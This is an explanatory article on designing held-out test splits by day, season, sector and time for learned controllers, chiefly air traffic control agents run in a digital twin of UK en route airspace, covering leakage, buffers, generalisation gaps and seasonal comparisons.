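# Testing learned controllers on held-out scenarios: splits by season, traffic pattern, sector and time interval

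## What a learned controller is tested on, and why the test scenarios must be new

A learned controller is a program that learns to make decisions from data or simulated experience, whereas an ordinary control program follows rules that an engineer wrote. Researchers have trained such programs, or agents, to race drones, balance power grids, steer balloons and direct aircraft. A held-out test measures an agent's performance in situations that its developers did not use to train it or to choose between versions. This method is standard across machine learning, but it takes more care with a controller than with an image classifier, for example, because each test case is a sequence of events that the agent's decisions change.

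In drone racing, agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator) have flown faster than the best human pilots on tracks where the agents had practised. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had each practised on a single track on unfamiliar ones, and measured a success rate of 0.0%. Adding one gate along the path an agent already flew was enough to make it crash. Human pilots, including novices, can usually complete a new track on their first attempt.

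Air traffic control is the main case here, and it is still manual work. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that existing tools point out possible conflicts and predict flight paths, but none makes the controller's decisions. Interest in using AI is growing. Rose reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that the US Federal Aviation Administration launched an $875 million effort in September 2026 to make American airspace more efficient, partly with AI.

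### The controller's task

En route air traffic controllers manage aircraft as they climb, cruise and descend between airports. The airspace is divided into blocks called sectors, each the responsibility of one controller. The London Area Control Centre has 32 base sectors, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026). Staff merge these into larger sectors when traffic is light, so 5 to 15 merged sectors are typically open at a time.

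A controller issues clearances, which are instructions the pilot must follow, such as to fly a heading, go direct to a waypoint, climb now, descend to be level by a given point, change speed, or contact the next sector's frequency. For a single aircraft at a single moment, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, count about 70 possible headings in steps of 5 degrees, plus about 20 levels between 20,000 and 40,000 feet.

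Controllers of neighbouring sectors agree on the level, point and approximate time at which each flight will cross from one sector to the next. These agreements are called coordinations. If a flight leaves at the wrong level, the next controller has to deal with it. The controller's most important task is to keep aircraft apart. Two aircraft lose separation when they are both less than 5 nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically.

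Instructors expect more than that minimum. Carvell and colleagues describe a fail-safe way of working in which the clearances already issued would keep all aircraft apart even if the controller issued no more. Clearing a climbing aircraft to a level 1,000 feet below a crossing one ensures separation, but letting it climb through the crossing aircraft's level and expecting to turn it in time does not, even if the two never come close. An agent can therefore control unsafely and still finish a run without a loss of separation.

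### How a digital twin runs a scenario

A scenario is one test case and consists of an airspace, a set of flights, the weather, a start time and a duration. Developers need a simulator to run these tests because they cannot let an untested agent control real aircraft. A recording alone is not enough, since it shows only what happened after the clearances a person gave, and the simulator must work out what would have happened after different clearances.

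Project Bluebird, a partnership of the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin of London's en route airspace, a simulator built from operational data and checked against it. The data cover more than 20 million flights since 2016. In the runs that Pepper and colleagues describe, the user picks one or more sectors to simulate, and aircraft outside them follow their recorded tracks. When control of a flight passes to a simulated sector, the twin stops replaying its track and starts computing its motion, and the aircraft follows the agent's instructions. The flight remains simulated until it leaves the airspace. A simple pilot model between the agent and the aircraft can delay an instruction. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft.

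This arrangement gives the agent real traffic at the edges of its sector and can run a single sector at up to 50 times real speed. But a replayed aircraft keeps to its recorded path whatever the agent does, so the surrounding traffic cannot adapt to an unusual decision. How closely the simulated aircraft match real ones has to be tested separately.

Controllers do not know an aircraft's mass or its airline's habits, so the twin draws climb rates and speeds at random from distributions it learned from past flights. The same scenario therefore plays out a little differently on each run.

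### What Keane and colleagues propose

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the project's plan for choosing test scenarios. The plan takes the form of an assurance case, a nested argument in which evidence supports lower claims and these support one overall goal. Property Claim 10 is that users can assess agents on key performance measures. For each sector, Keane and colleagues want a representative number of samples from different dates and times, diverse enough to cover seasons and traffic patterns. Storms and other unusual events "may need to be generated" synthetically. They also want separate training and testing sets, and call this split especially critical for agents whose training may not extrapolate well. With real traffic, they suggest, it may mean holding out certain sectors or time intervals.

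Keane and colleagues ask for tests that cover different seasons and traffic patterns, but they mention holding data out of training only for sectors and time intervals. A test set can cover a condition, such as winter mornings or busy Fridays, that the agent has already trained on. It could even cover all four seasons when the agent had trained on the day before and the day after every test day, and it would then be a poor test of how the agent handles new conditions. Withholding a whole season or traffic pattern from training would combine coverage with holding out, which goes a step beyond what Keane and colleagues ask for.

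The paper reports no results of such tests, gives no proportions for the split and names no sectors to withhold. It describes itself as a map of the evidence the project must still produce, and the authors say they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use.

### Scenarios as contexts

Notation from reinforcement learning research makes these choices precise. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word context for whatever distinguishes one test case from another and stays fixed during a run. For air traffic, the context c includes the sector's shape, the flights and their plans, the wind, and the time and place of any storm that will start mid-run. Contexts come from a probability distribution p(c), which describes how often each kind of situation arises.

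Write J(π, c) for the expected performance of agent π on scenario c, averaged over the random draws within the run. J may stand for any measure on which more is better, such as the share of flights that leave the sector as coordinated with separation ensured. The generalisation gap is then

G(π) = mean of J(π, c) over the training contexts − mean of J(π, c) over the test contexts.

The survey treats a simulator's random seed as chance and excludes it from the context. A thousand runs of one recorded morning, each with newly drawn climb rates, are therefore still one scenario. If the agent trained on that morning, none of these runs tests it on a new scenario.

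A controller can perform worse in testing than in training even when the conditions have not changed. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent typically overfits when it trains on few environments, even if they come from the same distribution as the test environments. For this reason, researchers using Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, usually train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full range.

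A test scenario can also be new in more than one way, and the survey's distinctions apply to air traffic. Suppose an agent has trained on busy hours with light wind and on quiet hours with strong wind.

- Another busy hour with light wind, from a day that the agent has not seen, is a new sample of familiar conditions. The survey's term is interpolation.
- A busy hour with strong wind is a new combination. The agent has met both conditions, but never together (combinatorial interpolation).
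- A wind stronger than any in training lies outside the training range (extrapolation).

These differ a good deal in difficulty. According to the survey, interpolation along a measurable scale is likely to be the easiest and extrapolation to an unseen category the hardest, and standard reinforcement learning probably won't manage extrapolation at all without prior knowledge or adaptation. A sector's identity is a category, so no sector lies between two others in the way that 40 knots lies between 30 and 50. A new sector therefore counts as extrapolation unless its features, such as the number of routes and crossings, fall within the range that training covered.

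Training on more varied scenarios can extend the training range to include test cases that were outside it. When Green and colleagues trained one agent on a changing supply of generated racetracks, it completed unseen tracks 69.8% of the time, while agents trained on a single track completed none.

### Separating novelty from difficulty

The gap G can mislead in any split by season or sector, because the test scenarios may be easier or harder than the training ones whatever the controller. According to the survey, an agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and the size of a gap may mean little when scores on the two sets are not comparable. In an invented example, an agent trains on summer traffic, and its score is the percentage of flights that it handles correctly. The reference is a controller that already knows the conditions in each row.

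| Scenarios | Agent | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summer days (training) | 90 | 91 |
| Winter days (test) | 90 | 98 |
| Stormy days (test) | 70 | 72 |

On winter days the raw gap is 90 − 90 = 0, which looks like perfect generalisation. But winter traffic in this example is light, and a reference controller trained on it scores 98. The agent trails the reference by 8 points in winter and by 1 in summer, so the raw gap misses a loss of 7 points. On storm days the raw gap is 20, which overstates the loss because the reference does almost as badly. The agent trails it by only 2 points, and subtracting the summer shortfall leaves 1. The corrected gap is the agent's shortfall against the reference on the test set, minus its shortfall on the training set.

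The correction helps developers find the cause, but it does not make a score of 70 acceptable in a storm. Whether to use the agent still depends on the uncorrected test score.

In real data, too, a model can perform poorly on a test group for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift (a systematic difference between training and test conditions), describes predictions about New York police stops that were much worse for some racial groups and locations. The disparities did not shrink when the researchers trained models on those groups and locations, so unfamiliarity could not explain them. The researchers suspected that the records for those groups and locations were noisier.

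An average score can also hide a failure. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), researchers trained five language models, each on mathematics problems of one difficulty level. Their average scores were nearly identical, although the models trained on easy problems struggled with hard ones. Similarly, the average from an air traffic test that mixes quiet nights with summer peaks could hide poor performance at some traffic levels. Reporting results separately for each level would show it.

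The reference can be an agent trained on the test conditions. Green and colleagues trained a specialist for each of four test tracks. In simulation, their general agent took 5.14 seconds to lap the SplitS track and 3.20 seconds to lap the Kidney track, while the specialists took 4.70 and 2.34 seconds. The general agent therefore took about 9% longer than the specialist on SplitS and 37% longer on Kidney, so it flew worse on Kidney, which its lap times alone could not show. Language-model researchers use the same method. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that models trained on one population of prompts lost, on average, 73% of comparisons with models trained on the population used for the test.

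For air traffic, such a reference controller needs to be trained on scenarios from the test conditions that are not used in the test. Where records are scarce, as with storms, the reference may perform poorly, which makes the agent look better than it is.

Human performance is the other possible reference. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compared human and model scores on an old and a new reading test for this purpose. Keane and colleagues propose that an agent must keep aircraft separated at all times and should match experienced controllers on other measures, according to a statistical test. Recorded traffic already shows how the controllers on duty handled the same flights, though with real aircraft instead of simulated ones. A generated storm has no such record, so someone would have to control the traffic around it in the simulator.

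Human grading is usable but imprecise. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would be full agreement, and they were about as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring trainees. Such grades can reveal a large failure on new traffic, but a difference of a few points could easily come from the choice of instructor.

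*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out assumptions that limit how far an agent's score on a new scenario can fall below the best possible score. Suppose that any controller's score changes by at most L × d between two scenarios a distance d apart, and that the agent scores within ε of the best possible on every training scenario. If a test scenario is at distance d from the nearest training scenario, the best controller for the test scenario scores at most L × d lower on the training scenario, and the agent scores at most ε below that. The agent can lose at most another L × d on the test scenario, so its shortfall there is at most ε + 2Ld. A larger model can reduce only ε, while more varied training scenarios reduce d.

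The first assumption is the most likely to fail. According to the same paper, it may not hold when tasks differ by abrupt changes in structure, and two sectors with different route layouts could well differ in that way.

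## How to split recorded traffic without leakage

The simplest way to obtain test scenarios is to cut a recording of real traffic into short pieces and set some aside at random. But most of the test scenarios then closely resemble training ones, so the agent's score partly reflects what it remembers. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the test scenarios reaches training and inflates the test results.

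### Why scenarios from one recording are related

Suppose developers cut one day of traffic in one sector into 48 windows of 30 minutes and randomly assign each window, with an 80% chance of training and a 20% chance of testing. (This ratio is common. Keane and colleagues report a "standard 80:20 train-test split" for their twin's model of climbs and descents.) A test window in the middle of the day has one window before it and one after. The probability that both are outside training is 0.2² = 0.04, so the probability that at least one is in training is 96%. The day yields 9.6 test windows on average, of which only about 0.4 have no neighbour in training. Keeping only those would leave about two test windows for every five days of recording.

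Neighbouring windows share flights. An aircraft that enters the sector at 10:20 and leaves at 10:40 appears in two windows, with the same route, type and agreed exit level. If it crosses another aircraft's path at 10:35, the agent may already have trained on both aircraft in the earlier window. The leak is worse for an agent that learns by imitating recorded controllers, as one of Project Bluebird's agents partly does, because the clearance that resolved the conflict may be in its training data.

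Windows further apart still share the day's weather and often the same arrangement of merged sectors. The chance that none of the day's other 47 windows is in training is 0.2⁴⁷, effectively zero, so a random split of windows almost never tests the agent on a new day.

Timetables also link different days. Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic flows across Europe, has forecast traffic a few days ahead by giving each expected flight the flight plan of a similar flight from previous weeks. Marcos, García-Cantú and Herranz (2018) describe this method in *A Machine Learning Approach to Air Traffic Route Choice Modelling* and show that repetition varies by route. They fitted a simple baseline to flights from early 2016 and compared its predictions with the number of flights on each route in early 2015. The correlation was 0.98 for Amsterdam to Milan but −0.35 for Istanbul to Paris, where charges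 and route choices had changed.

### How far random splits inflate results

Leakage is common in machine-learning research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of it in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. In four studies that predicted civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks.

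The most direct measurement for learned controllers comes from driving. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark that gives models a score of up to 100 for planning a car's path from the sensor data of a real drive. In the standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. Their new split, by geographic region, reduced that share to 0.2%. They trained each model once on each split and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on.

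The three models that used cameras or laser scanners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on the regional split. A baseline that received only the car's own motion, and so could not recognise places, lost 1.5 points, which roughly indicates how much the change in training data matters without any memory of places. One model, DiffusionDrive, lost 6.9 points at spots that a training drive in the standard split had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

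The averages understate the effect on safety. With the regional split, the share of scenes in which the model failed completely and scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR.

Poh and colleagues would have missed most of this if they had scored each version on its own split's test set, as benchmarks usually do. That comparison showed losses of only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and a gain of 2.3 for the baseline, because the two test sets contained different mixes of scenes.

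Löwens and colleagues found some contrary evidence when they removed all Pittsburgh scenes from the training data and DrivoR's score did not drop. Their benchmark partly uses scenes artificially redrawn away from the recorded path. Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with two other models on scenes as recorded, and both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues did not settle whether the inflation persists in redrawn scenes.

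The same doubt applies to air traffic, because in a digital twin the aircraft leave their recorded tracks once the agent gives its own clearances. Remembering a recorded day may then help the agent less than remembering a street, although the entry times, flight plans and wind remain as recorded. Developers could measure the effect as Poh and colleagues did, by training one agent on randomly chosen windows and another on whole days, then testing both on windows that neither has trained on.

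Models that draw a road map from a car's sensors show larger losses. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that switching from standard splits to geographically separate ones lowers accuracy, on a scale of 0 to 100, by an average of more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. The larger drop is on the dataset whose standard splits overlap more (about 85% for nuScenes and 54% for Argoverse 2). But nuScenes is also the smaller dataset, and the paper describes it as too small for training such models, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

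When two splits give different scores, we need to know the true error to tell which score is right. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, simulated 100 landscapes and predicted how many animals of a species lived in each place. They calculated the true error by applying each landscape's model to the other 99. Random splits gave error estimates that were much too low, while splits into spatial blocks gave estimates far closer to the true error.

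Marcos and colleagues tested their models of airlines' route choices on a random 30% of flights from the training period and on flights from another year. For Istanbul to Paris, the error was around 10% on the random sample and higher on the other year. For the Canary Islands to London, the two errors were similar. The other year also had different charges and less congestion, so leakage may not explain the whole increase in error on the Istanbul route.

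### Splitting step by step

Developers can avoid most leakage by deciding what the test should show before they divide the data.

1. State the claim. "The agent can handle this sector on new days" and "the agent can handle new sectors" need different splits.

2. Choose the group to hold out. The first claim calls for holding out days and the second for holding out sectors. If it is unclear whether a group is large enough, try a larger one. Roberts and colleagues did this with satellite tracks of 43 elk. Their model of where elk go looked outstanding when they held out random positions and clearly worse when they held out whole animals. Separating the animals' home ranges as well made no further difference, so holding out whole animals was enough. Developers of a traffic agent could compare days with weeks in the same way.

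3. Assign whole groups. All windows from one day go into the same set, along with every rerun and every altered copy. Some software creates conflicts by shifting recorded flights in time, according to Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, in *Designing Scenarios for Controller-in-the-Loop Air Traffic Simulations*. Such scenarios belong with the day they came from. To keep the sets comparable, developers can repeat the random assignment of groups many times and keep the version in which the sets are most alike.

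4. Leave a buffer. Discard enough traffic between the sets to outlast the longest flight or weather system. Suppose that weather systems last up to two days and that developers want 70 test days from one year. Ten separate test weeks, each with two discarded days on either side, use 110 days and leave 255 for training. Seventy scattered days, each with its own buffers, would use 350 and leave 15.

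5. Remove near-duplicates. A buffer of a few days does not stop next Tuesday's timetable from repeating this Tuesday's. If the claim is about ordinary traffic under the same timetable, the repetition is realistic and only copied scenarios need to go. If it is about new traffic patterns, remove test scenarios in which most flights match a training scenario in route, aircraft type and entry time. Call-signs are not enough to identify a flight, because, as Kupfer and colleagues point out, an arriving flight sometimes departs again the same day under the same one.

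6. Fit scaling and features on training data only. Marcos and colleagues scaled route lengths and charges to lie between −1 and 1 in the training set, then applied the same factors to the other sets, even though some values could then fall outside that range. One of the civil war studies did the opposite and filled in missing values using training and test data together, as Princeton University notes. For a traffic agent, this step includes grouping routes into types and choosing which measurements the agent receives.

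7. Set aside a validation set in the same way, with its own groups and buffers, for choosing between versions of the agent.

Developers should then check how much overlap remains and whether the split changed anything else. In the regional driving split, the few remaining overlaps are at the borders between regions. The split also raised Singapore's share of the training scenes from 6.1% to 9.4%, although every city appears in every set.

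Researchers often call a split "grouped" if it uses ready-made units such as days, and "blocked" if it uses continuous stretches of time or space. In the broader sense used here, both are blocked splits because they keep whole groups together. The options differ in what can still leak:

| Split | Unit of assignment | What training and test sets may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Single windows | Flights, weather and timetable |
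| Grouped | Single days | Flights around midnight, weather lasting overnight, timetable |
| Blocked | Runs of two weeks, for example | Flights and weather where two runs meet, timetable |
| Buffered | Runs of days with discarded days between them | Timetable |

In the simulated landscapes, the model's errors were correlated over about 10 grid cells. A buffer of that length was sufficient, but blocks without buffers had to be substantially larger. Roberts and colleagues treat the measured distance as a minimum, because overfitting can hide some of the correlation.

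### When a blocked split is too pessimistic

Blocked splits can also make a model look worse than it is. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, using a 928 by 1,642 kilometre area of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing map of forest biomass as the truth, so they could calculate the actual error of a model trained on only 500 points. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the points.

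Random cross-validation (splitting the data into random parts and using each part once as the test set) estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when they were clustered. Two spatial methods overstated the error in every case. One of them discarded all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point, a circle that can cover a quarter of the whole area.

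The objection is that a test of a map should estimate its average accuracy over the whole map, including places close to training points. A random sample includes those places in the right proportion, whereas a test that excludes them measures accuracy only in the harder places. By the same reasoning, an agent that will work in a familiar sector under a familiar timetable should be tested on plenty of familiar traffic.

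This does not justify splitting windows at random, however. Wadoux and colleagues recommend sampling from the population on which people will use the model. For a traffic agent, that population is future traffic, and no future half-hour will have a training window immediately after it. The clustered case is the better comparison. Random splitting failed there because every test point had training points nearby, while most of the map did not.

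The objection applies more strongly to very large blocks. If developers hold out every July, they measure how the agent performs without having trained on any July, which is too harsh a test if the agent in use will have trained on earlier Julys. Roberts and colleagues had already warned that blocks can remove whole ranges of conditions from training. They advise making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading conditions evenly across them. In their simulation, the estimates from blocked splits were most accurate when the researchers left out test sites whose conditions did not occur in training.

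More recently, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) proposed matching the split to the model's intended use in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*. They measure the distance from each prediction location to the nearest training point, then choose a split in which the test points lie at similar distances from the training points. When they repeated and extended the Amazon experiment, the matched split gave reliable estimates except where the model had to predict for an entirely new region. In that case even the matched split and the spatial blocks were too optimistic, so a blocked split does not guarantee a cautious estimate.

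For an air traffic agent, the distance can be measured in time. Suppose developers retrain the agent every Sunday night and use it for the following week. A test on the week immediately after the training data matches that use. The buffer only needs to keep the same flight from appearing in both training and test data, because Monday's weather will also continue Sunday's when the agent is in use. If they train the agent once and use it for a year, the test traffic should extend a year beyond the training data. Linnenbrink and colleagues also measure distance by the model's inputs, which for traffic might include wind and the number of aircraft, since two days can be months apart and still very similar.

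### Choosing between versions

An agent's performance often rises and falls during reinforcement learning, so developers save copies (checkpoints) at intervals and keep the best. If they pick it by its score on the test set, they report the highest of many noisy scores. Suppose that 20 checkpoints all handle 80% of flights correctly and that each score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the chosen checkpoint would appear to handle about 83.7%. The inflation is smaller if all the checkpoints face the same scenarios, because they then share some of the error.

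Using different scenarios for development and testing does not always prevent leakage. Suppose an agent trains in sectors A, B and C, and developers choose the checkpoint that does best on Monday's traffic in sector D. If they then test it on another day's traffic in D, no scenario is repeated, but D is no longer an unseen sector because it influenced the choice. They should choose the checkpoint using a fifth sector, E, and keep D for the test. The same rule applies when they adjust the training rewards, the agent's safety margins or a language model's prompt.

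A random validation set creates a different problem by favouring versions that have memorised details. Roberts and colleagues simulated body sizes in related species and compared methods for choosing between models of increasing complexity. Random splits were among the methods that found the right structure in only 12–18% of runs. When these methods failed, they usually chose a model that was too complex. The best method, a regression that accounted for the species' relatedness, succeeded in 60% of runs, and blocked splits also performed well.

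The agent's inputs can also cause leakage if they include information that would not be available in use. Project Bluebird's twin avoids one such case by giving the agent a wind forecast instead of the wind that moves the aircraft. Developers should also withhold a flight's recorded exit time, because it partly reflects the clearances the human controller gave.

### Agents built on language models

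Developers who build an agent on a large language model do not control most of its training data. The model was pretrained on huge amounts of text before they received it, and that text may include aeronautical charts, flight records or reports on incidents that later serve as test scenarios. Project Bluebird uses models such as GPT-5 to write scenarios, without further training. Keane and colleagues assume that the models' learning process is sufficiently documented and verified elsewhere. That may be reasonable for a scenario writer whose output the team can check, but a held-out test depends on knowing what the agent has already learned.

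Some training text about an airspace is acceptable. Human controllers know a sector's boundaries and routes, and the agent would have this information when deployed. Including it in training undermines a claim about performance in unfamiliar sectors, but not a claim about new traffic in a known sector. A report explaining how controllers resolved a particular conflict is leakage if the same conflict is in the test.

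The safest test material is traffic recorded after the model's training data ends. Unpublished older recordings are next best, provided nobody has used them to train the model. Developers can also change the call-signs and waypoint names in a scenario and mirror its map, flight paths and wind, which preserves the distances between aircraft. If the agent does much worse on the altered copy, it was probably relying on memory, although the unfamiliar names could also explain the drop.

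A language model should not be tested on scenarios it generated, because it may produce the kinds of conflict it resolves most easily. The scenarios would then be new but not a fair sample of difficult traffic. Keane and colleagues raise the related concern that it is unclear how to separate the accuracy of synthetic data from the agents that train on it. Using recorded traffic, or scenarios written by people or by a different model, makes the test less dependent on the model being tested.

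## Holding out seasons and time intervals

A test on randomly chosen days measures how an agent performs on new days from a period it has already trained on. But airspace changes over months and years. An agent that handles an unfamiliar day in June may struggle in January, or after a change to the routes through its sector. To test for this, developers have to hold out longer periods and choose them so that they can separate the effect of a new season from the effect of a new year.

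### What changes over time

Winds over Britain are generally stronger in winter, and an aircraft cleared to fly a heading drifts with the wind because the pilot does not correct for it. In six minutes, a crosswind of 30 knots moves the aircraft 3 nautical miles sideways, and one of 100 knots moves it 10. Two aircraft on headings in the same wind drift together, but an aircraft following its planned route corrects for the wind. Suppose an agent has learned in light winds how far to turn one aircraft so that it passes behind another that is on its route. In a winter jet stream, the same turn could put the aircraft 7 nautical miles from its intended position, which is more than the minimum separation of 5. The agent receives a wind forecast, but it may not have learned to use it if the wind had little effect in training.

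Temperature affects how fast aircraft climb. In the performance model for Keane and colleagues' twin, the climb rate includes the factor (T − ΔT)/T, where T is the standard temperature at that height and ΔT is the correction for the day. At 20,000 feet the standard temperature is about 249 kelvins, so air 10 degrees warmer than standard lowers the climb rate by about 4% through this factor alone, and air 10 degrees colder raises it by about 4%. After five minutes at roughly 2,000 feet a minute, the same aircraft would be about 800 feet higher on the cold day than on the warm one, compared with a vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet.

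Traffic varies by time of day, season and year. European airlines fly more in summer, when holiday routes are open. Summer also brings most of the thunderstorms, which are rare enough that developers may have to generate them. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025 that British controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day and that NATS expects jet travel to increase by 2% a year. At that rate, an agent trained on three-year-old traffic would face about 6% more flights, which is small compared with the difference between quiet and busy periods of the day.

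The number of flights varies with the time of day, and airlines' route choices may too. Marcos and colleagues sorted flights by arrival time into four groups, which covered the morning peak, the afternoon peak and the quieter periods, because airlines may try harder to avoid delay early in the day, when a late aircraft also disrupts its later flights. An agent trained mainly on afternoons may therefore encounter different route choices in the morning.

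Aviation authorities publish revisions to routes, waypoints and sector boundaries on fixed dates 28 days apart, a schedule called the AIRAC (Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control) cycle. Many revisions leave a given sector alone, but when one does affect it, an agent's performance could drop overnight. Project Bluebird's twin uses the sector definitions that were in force on the date of each recording, according to Pepper and colleagues, so a test on later traffic can include routes that did not exist during training. Developers should record which cycle each scenario comes from and report results separately for scenarios in which the sector had changed.

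### Four ways to hold out time

| Design | Training data | Test data | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random days | Most days in a period | The other days in that period | Performance in familiar conditions |
| Forward split | Traffic up to a chosen date | Traffic after that date | How an agent would have done if it had entered service then |
| Repeated forward splits | Traffic up to each of several dates | Traffic after each date | How quickly performance falls after training ends |
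| Leave one season out | Every season except one, in all years | The missing season | Whether skills learned in other seasons carry over |

A forward split is the closest match to real use, since an agent in service always works on traffic that came after its training. It can still be hard to interpret. Suppose an agent trains on traffic up to the end of March and its score falls from 90 in April to 80 in July. The agent may be getting out of date, or July may simply be more difficult. Write h for the number of months since training ended and m for the calendar month of the test. A simple model of the score is

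score = a + S(m) − A(h) + noise,

where a is the agent's average level, S(m) is the effect of the month and A(h) is the loss from age. With a single cut-off date, July always comes at h = 4 in the first year of testing, so S and A change together and the developers cannot separate them, however many July days they test.

Repeating the split with different cut-off dates solves this. Suppose the developers train four agents with cut-offs at the end of September, December, March and June, then test them all on the same traffic from the following July. That July is the 10th, 7th, 4th and 1st month after their respective cut-offs. Because all four agents control the same traffic, the differences between their scores mostly reflect their age. Each agent should train on only the latest 12 months before its cut-off, so that every agent sees each season once and newer agents don't have more data.

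The four agents share a training method, so the result describes only that method and not any individual agent. With reinforcement learning, a second agent trained on the same data may also score differently. Developers should therefore train several agents at each cut-off, or they could mistake an unlucky training run for the effect of age.

The loss from age can guide how often to retrain. If most of that loss appears after the first revision of the airspace, it may be worth training a new agent for every 28-day cycle. But that means 13 new agents a year, and each one needs testing before it enters service.

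Leaving out a season is too harsh a test for most agents, because in service they will have trained on earlier examples of that season. It also lets agents train on days after the test period, which is impossible in service. The test is most informative when an agent will have to operate in winter without having trained on one, for instance because a spring redesign of the airspace has made older records less useful. It also gives some idea of how an agent might perform in a season unlike any on record.

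### Separating a season from a year

Suppose developers train an agent on traffic from March to November 2024 and test it on the following winter. The test days differ from the training days in season, but also in that winter's particular storms and airline schedules, which may include a new route opened in December. If the agent does badly, the developers do not know whether it would do badly in winter generally or only in that winter.

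To separate the two, they need several years of records and agents that differ in what they have missed. It helps to count years from July to June, so that each winter falls within one year. For a test on days from the winter of 2024–25, the developers could train four agents on equal numbers of days. The scores here are invented:

| | Training includes 2024–25 | Training excludes 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
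| Training includes winters | 92 | 89 |
| Training excludes winters | 86 | 81 |

The agent that scored 92 trained on other days from the same winter, excluding the test days and their buffers. The agent that scored 89 trained on other winters but on nothing from 2024–25. Removing winters from training lowers the score by 6 points when the rest of 2024–25 is available and by 8 when it is not, an average of 7. Removing 2024–25 lowers it by 3 points when other winters are available and by 5 when they are not, an average of 4. Developers who trained only the best and worst of these agents would see an 11-point drop but could not tell how much of it came from removing winters and how much from removing the year. All four agents control the same flights, so a hard or easy winter affects every score.

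This result comes from only one winter. Suppose the developers repeat the comparison for four winters and find losses of 7, 2, 9 and 6 points when winters are removed from training. The average loss is 6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. If losses are roughly normally distributed across winters, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. Testing more days in each winter would make the four figures more precise but would not increase the number of winters sampled.

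Comparing four agents for each of four winters takes 10 agents rather than 16, because two of the four can be reused for every winter. One of these trains on all years and seasons except the test days, and the other trains on all years without their winters. Each winter then needs two more agents of its own. However, if a shared agent happens to train badly, it distorts the results for all four winters. Project Bluebird's records go back to 2016, which is long enough for this design, although developers would have to treat the pandemic years separately because there was so little traffic.

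Marcos and colleagues used one part of such a design when they tested route-choice models in 2018. They trained on three 28-day cycles from January to March 2016 and took their test data from two cycles in January to early March 2015. The season was nearly the same, so a change in error had to come from something else. However, the test data came from before the training period and were not entirely held out. The researchers used the first 2015 cycle to work out which routes airlines were flying, and tested the models only on the second. An air traffic agent would have a similar advantage if its developers updated its sector map before the test without retraining the agent. This advantage is realistic because a controller also learns about new routes before they open.

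A trial over the Atlantic will run in live traffic in two successive winters. According to Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI), Operation Blue Skies will use AI models to find small altitude changes that prevent warming contrails in the oceanic airspace called Shanwick. Much of the contrail warming there occurs between November and February, so most of the trial flights will take place in the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28, on about 20 to 40 days each winter. The models advise on where to intervene and do not control the traffic, but the plan includes the repetition that a seasonal test needs. If the results differ between the two winters, the researchers will know not to generalise from either one, though they will learn little about summer.

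Seasonal tests are simpler for some other controllers, such as those for heating systems and balloons, because they do not affect the weather they respond to. Developers can therefore run the same building or balloon through another year's weather without changing anything else. They can largely do the same with wind and sunshine for a power grid, though demand also changes between years.

A digital twin allows something similar for aircraft. Pepper and colleagues note that both the forecast wind and the actual wind in their twin can be artificial or come from data. Developers could therefore combine July's flights with January's wind and compare the agent's score with its scores in ordinary July and January scenarios. If the agent does as badly as in January, wind is probably the main problem, and the agent needs more practice in strong winds instead of more winter traffic. Such combinations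 are not fully realistic, because airlines choose some routes to suit the wind, but they can show which feature of a season causes the trouble.

The season of the simulator's training data also matters. According to Keane and colleagues, the twin's model of climbs and descents was trained on flights from July to September 2019. A winter scenario in the twin therefore combines winter traffic and wind with aircraft behaviour learned from summer flights. The physics formula can account for colder air, but not for anything airlines do differently in winter. An agent could pass a winter test in the twin without encountering a realistic winter climb.

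### A model trained without January

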